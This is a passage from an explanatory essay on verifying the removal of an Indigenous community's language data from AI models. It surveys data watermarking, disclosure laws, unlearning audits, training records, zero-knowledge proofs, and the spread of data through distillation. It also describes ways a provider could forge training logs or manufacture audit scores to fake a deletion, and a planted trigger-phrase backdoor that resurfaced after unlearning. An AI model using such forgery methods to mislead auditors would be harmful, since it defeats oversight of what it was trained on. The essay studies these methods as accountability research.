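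Adding marks does not help with texts that providers have already collected. A provider's cleaning software may also remove the marks as stray symbols or repeated text. The ranking test requires the model's token probabilities, which a community may be unable to get from an ordinary chatbot.

Another method hides the mark in the choice of words. The publisher favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and a model trained on enough of the text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that testers can detect this preference if as little as 5% of the training text carries the mark. A 300,000-token dictionary would make up about 0.000005% of the Olmo 3 mix, so the method suits a model fine-tuned on the dictionary better than a general-purpose one.

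There is a serious objection to altering a language archive. A made-up sentence in an English newspaper does little harm to English, but learners of a small language may treat its dictionary as the final authority, memorise a false example and teach it to their children. Changing an elder's words, even slightly, could also break the agreement under which she recorded them.

Random strings outside the entries, such as in a page's hidden code, avoid this harm but are easier to filter out. A compromise would be to use two correct versions of the same sentence. For example, an editor could take two good English translations of each of 400 examples, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other private. A model not influenced by the published versions should favour them in about half the pairs. If it favours them in 58%, the result is 3.2 standard errors from chance. This would show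 that the published translations reached the model, but not by which route, because other sites may have copied them. The community should still decide whether even this much interference is acceptable.

### What providers have to disclose

A provider that has kept good records could search its files to find out whether a community's data was used. Two laws require some disclosure, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines both as they stood in January 2026.

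The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of data and whether copyright protects any of it. The European Commission supplies a template. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary covers the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. An earlier draft required "a description", but legislators weakened the requirement after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets.

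Neither law gives a community a way to look up its own texts. In its California statement, OpenAI mentions "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access". Google acknowledges in its statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues consider none of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

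They attribute these weaknesses to three fallacies. The **specification gap** is the gap between a law's goals and the disclosures it requires. A person who wants to know whether a provider used her data needs what they call membership access, a service that checks whether a given text is in the dataset, but they found no policy that required such a service.

The **enforcement gap** is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the US food regulator found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped random checks. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and penalties under the state's general unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. A private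 plaintiff must have lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, which would be hard for a nation to show. A company may therefore risk less by staying vague than by disclosing something that invites a copyright suit.

The **impact gap** is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. Disclosure is meant to let customers choose better products, which they can't do if every leading model is trained on much of the web. This approach suits a community even less, because the community objects to the provider's use of its data whether or not its members are customers. In its lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, makes the related argument that the disclosures would help competitors more than consumers.

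Membership access would help a community more than either summary. It is costly, and Shen and colleagues warn that it could reveal trade secrets, but it is technically possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for matching passages of 40 words or more to confirm that its test documents were new. A provider could offer a similar search that returned only yes or no, and could commit cryptographically to its dataset so that it could not change the contents later.

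The search would have to allow for differences in wording. A US court let authors inspect training data in a case against OpenAI, but Shen and colleagues point out that searching for exact strings would miss paraphrases, translations and text with typing errors. To search for the 300 ceremonial phrases, the nation would also have to type them into the provider's system. It could avoid this by searching for ordinary sentences from the same pages.

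## Proving that data was removed

Suppose the provider accepts that it trained on the nation's dictionary and, months later, reports that it has removed the sentences. Checking this report involves three parties. The nation is the data holder. The provider has the weights, training data and records, and it saves money if people believe it removed the sentences when it didn't. The auditor checks the claim on the nation's behalf, and may be a regulator, a hired expert or one of the nation's own staff.

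An auditor can examine the model's behaviour, its weights or the process that produced it. Without a reference model, behaviour can show that a removal failed but not that it succeeded. The weights may seem more promising because removal is meant to change them.

### Why weights alone cannot prove removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of a model's weights can establish whether data was removed. They imagine a dishonest provider that leaves its model unchanged but wants to convince an auditor that it retrained without a particular record. Their argument has five premises.

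1. Approximate unlearning counts as successful if the weights are close to weights that training without the record could have produced.
2. Each update moves the weights by the average push of the texts in a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average.
3. A provider that has logged its training can therefore find every batch that contained the record and write in another batch that would have moved the weights almost identically.
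4. An auditor who repeats the logged updates has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.
5. The altered log then passes the audit, although the provider has not changed a single weight.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that training with or without a given record can produce the same weights, and even the same series of checkpoints. A provider can therefore offer evidence only about its procedure, and only if it designed that procedure for outside scrutiny.

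In the two-weight model, the provider could replace text A in its log with a different text that has the same effect on the weights. Text A, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 1.5, moved the weights by 0.03 and 0.06 in the first step. A text with inputs 2 and 4 and target 2.1 would have moved them by exactly the same amounts. The model predicts 1.80 for it, which is 0.30 too low, so its pushes are 0.30 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.30 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.12, and the averaging halves them to 0.03 and 0.06. An auditor who repeated the step with this text would still get weights of 0.51 and 0.25.

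In a real model, the substitute has to match millions or billions of numbers at once. Thudi and colleagues show that large batches make this easier. The chance that a batch's average push lies at least ε away from the overall average is at most

σ²/(bε²)

where b is the number of texts in the batch and σ² measures how much the pushes of single texts vary. When b is large, most batches push the weights in nearly the same way. The proof lets the provider choose its batch size and draw on unlimited data, so it shows that forgeable datasets exist, not that any particular log can be forged. The experiments used only a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a random search found substitutes that left the weights about 0.000001 from their logged position.

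Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that an auditor can detect the known ways of faking a training record, and they called for more research into the threat. This weakens the third premise but not the conclusion about weights, because an auditor detects a fake by repeating the logged updates and can't do that with the weights alone.

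Thudi and colleagues also call approximate unlearning ill-defined, because a provider could do nothing and still satisfy the definition. This claim is too strong for retraining equivalence as defined earlier, which compares all the models a procedure might produce with all those retraining might produce. A provider that did nothing would usually fail this comparison, unless it could also choose the reference model's batches to suit itself. But the auditor receives only one model and cannot tell from it which procedure was used.

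A convincing claim that data was removed needs a procedure that removes it and evidence that the provider carried out that procedure. A provider could prove that it ran gradient ascent as announced, and the model might still hold most of the data that was meant to be removed.

### An audit that the provider computes

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, begin with a fair complaint: researchers test how well a method forgets, but not whether the provider can give the person who asked any evidence of deletion. They call this missing property auditability and measure it by comparing the original model with the unlearned one. For an answer y of n tokens to a question x, the audit statistic is

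G(x, y) = (1/n) × sum over the tokens of [log p_0(y_t) − log p_u(y_t)]

where p_0(y_t) is the original model's probability for token t, given the question and the tokens before it, and p_u(y_t) is the unlearned model's. If unlearning changed nothing, G is 0. If it made every token a tenth as probable, G is 2.3. The audit score is the AUC for telling withdrawn answers from retained ones by their G, so a score of 1 means that the two groups do not overlap.

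One study tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: auditability, forgetting, performance on retained data, and leakage, meaning whether an outsider can tell from the model's answers that the provider removed something. No method met all four in the main comparison, which used the TOFU benchmark. Negative preference optimization (NPO) failed only on retained data. A method that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" failed only on leakage, because its refusals revealed the removal.

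A high audit score is weak evidence of removal, however, because G measures distance from the original model, not closeness to the reference model. A model that had learned to produce nonsense when given text in the nation's language could score very well. Proper removal can also produce a low score. Suppose the original model gives each token of a widely quoted proverb a probability of 0.90, and a model retrained without the dictionary gives 0.85. G is then only 0.06, and the audit would find almost no sign of removal, although the provider had done exactly what retraining equivalence requires.

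The proposed remedy has two stages. In the first, the provider trains the unlearned model further to minimise

L = average over F of max(0, 6 − G) + average over R of a penalty on any gap

where F is the forget set and R is a sample of retained data. The first term falls to zero once G reaches 6 for every withdrawn answer, which makes its tokens about 400 times less probable than in the original model. The provider thus trains the model on the number that it will later present as evidence. For gradient ascent on a model with 8 billion weights, the audit score rose from 0.62 to 1.00 when the two stages removed 20 of the TOFU authors. This shows that a provider can manufacture a high score, which is a reason to trust the score less.

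The first stage also makes the removal easier for outsiders to notice, so the second stage hides it. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer. The system calculates G for the draft and releases it if G is low. If G is high, the system blocks the draft's content words and the original model tries again, up to three times. If every draft fails this check, the user receives the one with the lowest G.

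This system could satisfy only one of the seven meanings of removal, which is suppression. The unlearned model acts as a detector. The text that users read comes from the original model, which the provider trained on the withdrawn data and must keep running. The system therefore cannot achieve retraining equivalence, remove a body of knowledge or take the model out of use. It also does not end collection, delete stored copies or leave the data out of the next model.

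The suppression also lowered average performance on retained data by a third, from 0.569 to 0.380, on the news articles in MUSE. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this to shared names and phrasing, which made the system reject correct answers about retained articles. The system could likewise reject correct answers about a neighbouring people's stories. The researchers also warn that anyone with the weights could in theory use the trained gap to extract the withdrawn data, so the method is unsuitable for open weights without other safeguards.

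The nation would receive a score that only the provider can calculate, because only the provider holds both models. An auditor with independent access to both models could repeat the calculation, but it would still show only that the models differ.

### A record made during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records the training process. Liu and Sharma designed it so that researchers could trust one another's training runs, not for withdrawal. But a provider that retrained a model after a withdrawal could use it to show what data went into the new model.

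The system relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short numbers that software calculates from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A provider can therefore commit itself to a file by publishing the hash, without revealing the file.

1. Before the first update, the software records hashes of the starting weights and of the program that performs the updates.
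2. At each update, it records a hash of the whole batch and a simpler hash of every run of L tokens within it, where L is a fixed length.
3. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update.
4. Only then does it draw a random number that decides whether to check the update. In a check, it replays the update from the recorded batch and compares the results.
5. It signs every record and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter or drop a record later without breaking the chain.
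6. A verifier reads through the chain, confirms that each update starts where the last one ended, and checks that the finished model matches its recorded fingerprint.
7. To ask whether a text was used, the verifier hashes its runs of L tokens and searches for them among the recorded hashes. If none appears, the record supports a claim of exclusion.

The order of the third and fourth steps matters because the provider has to commit to a result before learning whether the software will check it.

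The fingerprint consists of weighted sums of the model's weights. For the two-weight model, it could be 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second. With weights of 0.534 and 0.274, that gives 0.540. Secretly changing one weight would change the fingerprint, but a provider could keep it the same by raising the first weight by 0.04 and lowering the second by 0.03. If the fingerprint had more sums, the provider would have to change more weights to keep them all the same. Each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, and the more weights the provider has changed, the more likely that weight is to be one of them.

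In the largest test, on a model with 2.02 billion weights, recording increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If running time rose by the same proportion in the $140 million training run estimated earlier, recording would add as much as $27 million. Checking the record takes much less work, since the verifier needs only one pass through it and a small, constant amount of memory.

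The software replayed 1% of updates in these tests. If a provider makes k false updates, and every replay of a false update exposes it, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of catching at least one false update is about 95% if there are 300 of them, but 1% if there is only one. These figures come from a simplified version of the paper's bound. In the worst case that Liu and Sharma prove, a false update can leave the fingerprint unchanged and escape even a replay, unless the one weight compared is among those altered. In practice, evasion looks difficult. When they optimised a model with 100 million weights to evade the fingerprint, the fingerprint detected every altered version they report.

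The simplified figures are still worrying for a small language. A 300,000-token dictionary fits easily into one batch of the size used for Olmo 3, so a dishonest provider could train on all of it in one falsely recorded update and have a 99% chance of escaping detection. One update would probably teach the model little, and repeating it would make detection more likely. If the provider spread the sentences over thousands of falsely recorded batches, a replay would almost certainly expose the deception.

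To check that data was excluded, an auditor needs the training data as well as the model. Most leading providers keep their training data secret, so they would have to share it, at least with an auditor bound to confidentiality.

The auditor also must trust the attesting program, which makes and signs the record on the provider's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume the provider cannot alter or imitate the program. They describe a cryptographic alternative that would not need this assumption, but chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

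The record covers one training run, not the earlier training that produced its starting weights. A provider could take a model already trained on the dictionary, train it further on other data, and produce an accurate record of that run in which the dictionary never appears.

### Why exact matching misses paraphrases and translations

Two hashes either match or they don't. Suppose L is 50 tokens and the digitised thesis modernises one spelling in a long passage from the dictionary. Every 50-token run that includes this word then produces a different hash.

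Short sentences are also hard to match. A 12-token example sentence cannot fill a run of 50 tokens, so each hash also covers the text around it. If the same sentence appears in a language course, the surrounding text is different, so the hashes are too. A provider could choose a smaller L, but then common phrases would produce matches in many unrelated texts.

A paraphrase may share only a few short phrases with the original, and a translation may share no tokens at all. An exclusion query could therefore correctly show that the nation's sentences were absent even if the model had learned their content from an English retelling.

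A search for partial matches would find many of the altered quotations, but it needs the text itself, not just its hashes. It would also miss most translations, so the auditor would need speakers of the language to decide whether two passages tell the same story.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the conflict between secrecy and checking, because it lets a provider convince an auditor that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The provider would commit to a dataset and a model, then prove that training on the dataset produces the model.

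*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to retraining. The provider commits once to the original dataset, along with a hidden list that marks each record 1 to keep or 0 to remove. In every update, the software multiplies each record's contribution by its entry, so records marked 0 have no effect on the update. The dataset stays fixed, which prevents the provider from secretly adding or dropping other records. The proof does not reveal which records were removed or how many.

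A provider could prove every calculation and still choose batches that imitate the withdrawn data, as Thudi and colleagues had already pointed out. Wang and colleagues therefore use a random function to select the batches, in a way that others can verify. Suppose one of 256 records is withdrawn and each batch holds ten. A provider choosing freely could search about 2.7 × 10^17 batches for a substitute, but verifiable random selection limits it to 26 batches in each pass through the data.

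Random selection does not help if somebody else's record is nearly the same as the withdrawn one and has nearly the same effect on the weights. The system can detect such records, but removing them may infringe the rights of whoever supplied them, and Wang and colleagues leave this problem open. For example, a neighbouring people may tell the same story as the nation that withdrew its version, and want its own version to stay. A proof can show the nation that the neighbour's version still influences the model, but it cannot settle whether that influence should remain.

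The largest model tested had only four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, and the proof covered one update with 50 records. The proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to check. The time needed to produce a proof grows in proportion to the number of updates. Liu and Sharma mention another system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If its time also grew in proportion to the number of weights, that system would take about 70 years on the same equipment to prove Olmo 3's nearly 700,000 updates, even before allowing for Olmo 3's much larger batches.

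Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, handle a far larger model by not proving each update. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 800 medical questions and answers. Producing a proof took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop. In their design, an authority such as a hospital regulator signs a description of the dataset, and the provider proves that it has tied the change in the weights to that dataset.

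This proof is useful for showing that a provider has named an approved source, but much less useful for showing that a withdrawal was honoured. It does not track the training, so it does not establish that the approved data alone produced the change. It also does not cover the texts used to train the original Llama model, which might include the dictionary.

Hardware attestation instead relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs a program out of its operator's reach and signs a statement of which program ran. Wang and colleagues object that an earlier study, which used one for unlearning, did not stop the provider from choosing convenient batches. Namazi and colleagues add that attackers can extract information from these environments indirectly, and that everyone has to rely on a central party. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal for large-model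 training by Peigné and colleagues, which uses dedicated hardware, but they describe it as a formal sketch. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the auditor would still have to check that the program and the dataset were the right ones.

### What verifiable removal requires

Several of these safeguards, marked "before training" in the list, work only if the provider sets them up before the training run that produces the model. A provider that has already trained a model without them can still set them up for a new run, such as retraining without the withdrawn data.

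1. The data holder and the provider agree on a forget set, including quotations and translations elsewhere, and on what removal means.
2. The provider keeps a record of where each text came from. (Before training)
3. It commits to the complete dataset, so that it cannot later present a different one. (Before training)
4. It documents the starting weights and what data shaped them, or starts from random weights. (Before training)
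5. It fixes the training program and lets verifiable randomness choose the batches. (Before training)
6. It sets up a signed record of every update, with random replays that it cannot predict. (Before training)
7. It uses a procedure that removes the data by design, such as full retraining, replay or sharding. (Before training, for replay and sharding)
8. It gives the auditor enough access to the training data to search for altered copies as well as exact ones.
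9. It shows that the model that users reach is the one the auditor checked, and repeats this for every updated or compressed version.

The ninth requirement is easy to overlook. An auditor could verify a retrained model while customers were still using the old one. Namazi and colleagues describe systems, such as zkLLM, that can prove a particular committed model produced a given answer. If the weights are open, anyone can compare the fingerprint of a downloaded copy with that of the audited model.

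### What a community could judge for itself

Speakers of a language can notice without an outside expert when a model reproduces a sentence found only in their dictionary. They can also read a provider's written statement that it retrained the model, but they would have to trust that statement unless a regulator could punish the provider for a false one.

The mathematical checks may be easy to run. A programmer in the community could run a published verification program on a signed training record, or check a small zero-knowledge proof in a fraction of a second. Interpreting a positive result is harder, because someone has to confirm that the hashes belong to the right model and to a complete copy of the dictionary, that the starting weights were clean, and that the verification program does what its makers claim. Most communities would need an expert for this.

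People who withdraw consent would not necessarily have to accept the provider's expert. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator trusted by users could carry out checks that are too costly for the users. A nation in dispute with its government may not trust that government's regulator, and could instead appoint its own auditor at the provider's expense and ask for a report in a form and language its members understand. Speakers of the nation's language would work with the auditor on altered quotations and translations, where they are the experts.

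The provider would probably object that an outsider chosen by the nation might expose its trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement could address much of that concern, and zero-knowledge proofs might address more of it if they become fast enough for large models.

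## Conditions under which training makes removal impossible

Many of the safeguards that make removal verifiable must be in place before training, and developers probably trained most existing models without them. The argument that nobody can now remove a community's data from those models has four premises.

1. The provider can no longer identify the records, because it merged many crawls and the texts also exist as copies and translations.
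2. It did not keep what exact removal needs, such as the order of the data, the random seeds and early checkpoints.
3. If it published the weights, it has no control over the copies.
4. The data's influence has passed to other models through fine-tuning and through text that the model wrote.

The first two premises are reasons the provider cannot produce a clean model, and the other two are reasons a clean model would not end the data's influence.

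### Finding the records

The same page can appear in many filtered versions of a crawl. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* counts more than 50 datasets based on Common Crawl, besides well-known ones such as Google's C4. Users have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times.

Requests to remove content from Common Crawl's archive have done little to eliminate the source copies. PPC Land summarises an investigation that Alex Reisner published in *The Atlantic* in November 2025. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights-holders, asked Common Crawl in July 2024 to remove its members' content. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer replied that about 50% had been removed. Reisner still found large quantities of the members' content in the archive, and according to the storage records, no content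 file had been modified since 2016.

Common Crawl's director disputes the charge of dishonesty. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) explains that the organisation's published files are fixed, so it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools. This accounts for the unchanged files but not for the lawyer's 50% figure. According to Tobitt, a trade body for US publishers complained in June 2026 that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost prevented it.

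Hiding the addresses makes it harder for a community to check whether its text has been removed. Reisner searched for the *New York Times* website in crawls from 2013 to 2022 and got "no captures", although most of those crawls contain its articles. A nation that asked Common Crawl to remove its dictionary might get the same result while developers continued to download the dictionary's sentences.

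An unchanged archive, however, makes the records easier for a provider to find. A provider that knows which crawls it used can look up the dictionary's pages by address, then search the rest of its data for partial matches. The first premise is therefore weak for exact copies and close quotations, but much stronger for translations, retellings and questions that another model wrote from a page, since these may share no address or wording with the original.

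Even text of that last kind can stay traceable if the developer records its origin from the start. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool for this. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model on questions and answers that another model had written from 10,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages, then used the tool's records to identify the forget set for a withdrawal request. Every unlearning run still left the fine-tuned model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep. Wikipedia is also unusually easy to trace, because it records who made each edit.

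### What the provider did not keep

The exact replay that Abdullah X demonstrated works only if the developer logged the training run as it happened, because nobody can reconstruct the log from the finished weights.

A complete log may not be enough either, because PyTorch, the training software he used, does not guarantee identical results across versions or devices. A provider that has since replaced its chips might be unable to repeat the training exactly, even with complete records.

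The second premise does not prove that exact removal is impossible, because replay is only one way to achieve it. A developer who has the retain set and enough money can also retrain from scratch, without a log or an old checkpoint.

Losing the retain set is more serious. A provider could rebuild some of it from Common Crawl's unchanged files, but perhaps not the books it licensed for a limited time or the pages it scraped itself. It could still train a model without the dictionary, but that model would differ from the old one in other ways, so nobody could tell which differences came from removing the dictionary.

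### Copies that nobody can recall

The third premise is true of open weights because the provider cannot recall downloaded copies. A court order to destroy a model would not reach other people who hold copies unless the court could identify them.

The provider can publish a corrected version and stop offering the old one, so that anyone who downloads the model afterwards gets the corrected version. But people who already use the old version have little reason to switch if the new one has lost a language they need. This problem does not arise for weights that the provider has kept on its own servers.

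### Influence passed from model to model

Fine-tuning passes on the influence of training data directly, because the new model starts from the old one's weights. Distillation passes it on through text, because a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Ding, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation*, measured what happens when a provider removes data from only the teacher model. They simulated a server with a 7-billion-weight model (the teacher) and 50 devices with smaller models (the students). Each device trained its model on four of TOFU's invented authors. In every round, the students learned from the teacher's answers to public prompts, and the teacher then learned from the students' answers. After ten rounds, the researchers used SimNPO to remove some of the data from the teacher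 and let the exchange continue.

The removed content came back. The overlap between the teacher's answers and the removed ones rose by up to 4.7 percentage points when the target was one device's authors, and by 6.4 points when it was ten authors from different devices. In a third test, the target was a set of planted examples that taught the models to give a wrong answer to a trigger phrase. The share of prompts with that phrase that got the wrong answer rose by 24 points. When the researchers retrained without the data, the rise was never more than 0.2 points.

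Whether the influence fades or grows depends on how often the models copy it. In a simple case of the paper's model, a teacher exchanges outputs with s students. Each model keeps a fraction λ of the leftover influence after its own training, and each transfer copies a fraction g of the sender's share. In the long run, every round multiplies the leftover influence by

λ(1 + g√s)

If λ = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the factor with four students is 0.96, and the influence slowly dies out. With nine students it is 1.04, and the influence grows until the provider corrects every model that still holds it or blocks the outputs that carry it. Ding and colleagues prove that correcting some of the models, but not all, is enough only when the factor is below 1.

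One proposed method corrects the models that would spread the most influence from the withdrawn data. It left 18% to 52% less of that influence in the system than the best alternative, using 6% to 12% of the resources. But it relies on a server that records every transfer, and nobody keeps such a record for public models, whose outputs anyone can save and train on.

The simulation also differs from ordinary distillation, in which the teacher does not learn from its students. Once corrected, an ordinary teacher would not reacquire the removed data from its students, although they would keep what they had learned. The data could still return if the provider later trained the teacher on web pages containing text the students had generated.

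Filtering a teacher model's outputs may not stop its traits from passing to a student model trained on them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher, instructed to love owls, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any sequence that hints at owls and train a student on the rest. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), traits pass in such experiments even after filtering, but not when teacher and student come from different base models.

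This is weak evidence that a student model could learn the nation's language from unrelated numbers, because a preference for owls is different from a vocabulary. It is more likely that a teacher model would write thousands of practice sentences in the language and a developer would train the student on them. Removing the dictionary from the teacher would then not change the student.

### Whisper and Meta's speech models

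OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system, in September 2022. It trained the system on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, or about 0.2%, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads Te Hiku Media, told Context that the communities the data came from should decide whether and how others use it. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

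In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) quote OpenAI's launch announcement, which presents the open release as a foundation for useful applications and further research. They also ask who gave OpenAI the right to make a derived work from Indigenous data and then open-source it, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how others may use their data, and retraining and re-releasing OpenAI's Whisper without the Māori language. Someone outside OpenAI replied that the company had released 11 models but not the dataset, so only OpenAI could retrain them.

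The respondent suggested suppression instead. Whisper begins each transcript with a marker for the language it has detected. A user can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero so that the model never chooses Māori. But each user must choose to do this and can undo it at any time, and the model keeps the weights that the Māori recordings helped to shape.

The first premise hardly applies to Whisper. OpenAI knew how many hours of Māori it had, so it must have sorted the audio by language. If it kept the files and labels, it could find most of the recordings, though perhaps not a Māori greeting in an English news bulletin. The community has much less information. In the same discussion, the user mahelona wrote that they did not want access to the data but wanted to know what it was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

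Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada from Faith Comes By Hearing's recordings, apparently in breach of the supplier's terms. Meta's side is available only through its critics. According to Pine, Meta employees reported in a 2024 paper that they had consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the models. The records are even easier to identify here because they came from a named supplier.

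The table applies the seven meanings of removal to both systems. It assumes that the companies still have their training data.

| Meaning | Whisper | Meta's voices for the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ending further collection and use | Available to OpenAI, but others can go on using the weights | Available to Meta, but open licences let others go on using the weights |
| Deleting stored copies | Available for OpenAI's own files | Available for Meta's own files |
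| Leaving the data out of the next model | Available, if the next model starts from fresh weights | Available, on the same condition |
| Suppression | Available only where OpenAI runs the model | Available only where Meta runs the model |
| Retraining equivalence | Available for a new release, but not for copies already downloaded | Available for a new release, but little may remain to train these voices on |
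| Removing a body of knowledge | Available for a new release trained without any Māori speech | Available for a new release without the four languages |
| Taking the model out of use | OpenAI can withdraw its own copies but not other people's | Meta can withdraw its own copies but not other people's |

To remove 0.2% of the audio from Whisper, OpenAI would have to retrain the model on the other 99.8%. Meta could avoid retraining if each of its four languages has its own voice system, because it could withdraw those systems without touching the rest. Neither company could change or delete copies on other people's computers.

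Removing all Māori speech from Whisper would also remove recordings by speakers who want the language included. Māori institutions should decide whether to remove it, but they could do so only if OpenAI disclosed whose recordings it had used.

### When a whole group withdraws at once

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting records at random, but real requests depend on who makes them and what those people know. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes deletion requests in two ways.

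An individual request depends only on the person's own record and what the model reveals. A collective request can draw on knowledge of the whole training set, as when a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' novels. Requests are adaptive if people can see how earlier deletions changed the model before they decide, and non-adaptive if everyone has to decide at the start.

The paper then examines how much each kind of request could worsen a model if the requesters want to do as much damage as possible. In its theoretical setting, the data consists of groups of identical examples. The model answers correctly for any group with at least one copy left and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. The provider honours each request by fully retraining the model.

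Suppose there are two groups, each covering half of the questions that users ask. Each has about 500 copies in the data, sometimes a few more and sometimes a few less, and the requesters may delete 500 records. Deleting most of a group achieves nothing, because one remaining copy is enough. Requesters who know the counts choose the smaller group and can delete all of it about 75% of the time. Those who don't know the counts have to guess which group is smaller, and succeed about 50% of the time. Each success raises the model's error rate by 25 percentage points, so the average damage is

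collective: 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 points

individual: 0.50 × 25 = 12.5 points

The ratio is 1.5, and Cianfarani and Cohen prove that collective requesters can sometimes do better by at least about this factor. Individuals who can react to earlier deletions improve their result by a factor of at least 1.064. Collective requesters gain nothing from reacting if the provider retrains fully, because they can work out the best choice in advance. How large the other gaps can get is an open question.

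The experiments used an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The researchers deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and retrained the model after each batch.

| How they chose the images | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By estimated contribution to accuracy, ranked once (collective, non-adaptive) | 81.6% |
| By estimated contribution to accuracy, ranked again as deletions went on (collective, adaptive) | 62.7% |

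The large gap between the last two rows is compatible with the theory that collective requesters gain nothing from adapting, because the theory concerns the best possible choice of images and the ranking was only an estimate. Full retraining depends only on which images are removed, so someone who knew the right 9,000 could have named them all at the start.

The evidence on individual requests is less clear. An individual version of the ranking did even less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were too noisy. The results also depended on the unlearning method. With SCRUB, an approximate method, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that such methods may withstand hostile requests better, but SCRUB may instead have removed less of the images' influence.

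The theoretical setting describes a nation withdrawing its dictionary quite well, even though the nation is not trying to damage the model and rarely knows what else is in the training data. If the language is one group of examples, removing the nation's own pages changes little as long as other sites have copies. Removing the last copies could reduce the model to guessing in that language while barely changing its average performance across all languages.

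Cianfarani and Cohen mention that a provider might repair the damage by collecting new data of the same kind. For a language, the provider would be collecting again what the nation has just withdrawn.

### After an open-weight release

Being able to request deletion after seeing what a model reveals matters most when a provider plans to publish the weights. In one of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, a company lets the public try a model and request deletions for a limited time. Bob finds that the model does not reveal his personal information, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together and publishes the final weights. That version does reveal Bob's information, and he can no longer do anything about it. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, he could still have requested deletion.

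The example is hypothetical, but its mechanism is plausible. Cianfarani and Cohen cite an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues removed the records most exposed to membership inference and found that other records became more exposed.

The same could happen between neighbouring peoples who tell versions of one story. Suppose one withdraws its version and the other, after trying the model, leaves its own in. The second version becomes the model's only source for the story, and the model may be more likely to reproduce it. The second people might have decided differently had it known this. A provider could reduce this risk by letting people test the model it intends to publish and repeating the process until nobody makes a new request. After publication, the second people can still withdraw its story from later models, but not from the copies in circulation.

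### Impossible, unrecorded or merely expensive

Most of these obstacles can be overcome in principle. One exception is the limit that *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves for gradient ascent on linear models.

Accepting a looser match hardly helps. In the two-weight example, each reversed step multiplies the error by 1.5, and therefore multiplies the squared distance between two models with different histories by 1.5² = 2.25. A provider that tolerated a squared distance 100 times larger would gain only about six more steps before at least one of the models missed the target.

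A provider cannot recall open weights unless every holder agrees to delete their copy. No amount of money or record-keeping would change this, although the obstacle is not mathematical.

Other obstacles exist only because nobody kept the records needed to replay a training run, trace a synthetic sentence to the page behind it, or find every student model that learned from a teacher model. For an existing model, the loss is usually permanent, but the provider can start keeping records for the next one.

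The other obstacles make removal expensive or laborious rather than impossible. Retraining a frontier model might cost $140 million, and searching trillions of tokens for altered quotations would require computing time and speakers of the language. Common Crawl probably faces the same kind of obstacle. Even if it cannot edit a published file, it could replace it with a new one that omits the withdrawn pages, though doing so across many petabytes would be a heavy burden for a small nonprofit.

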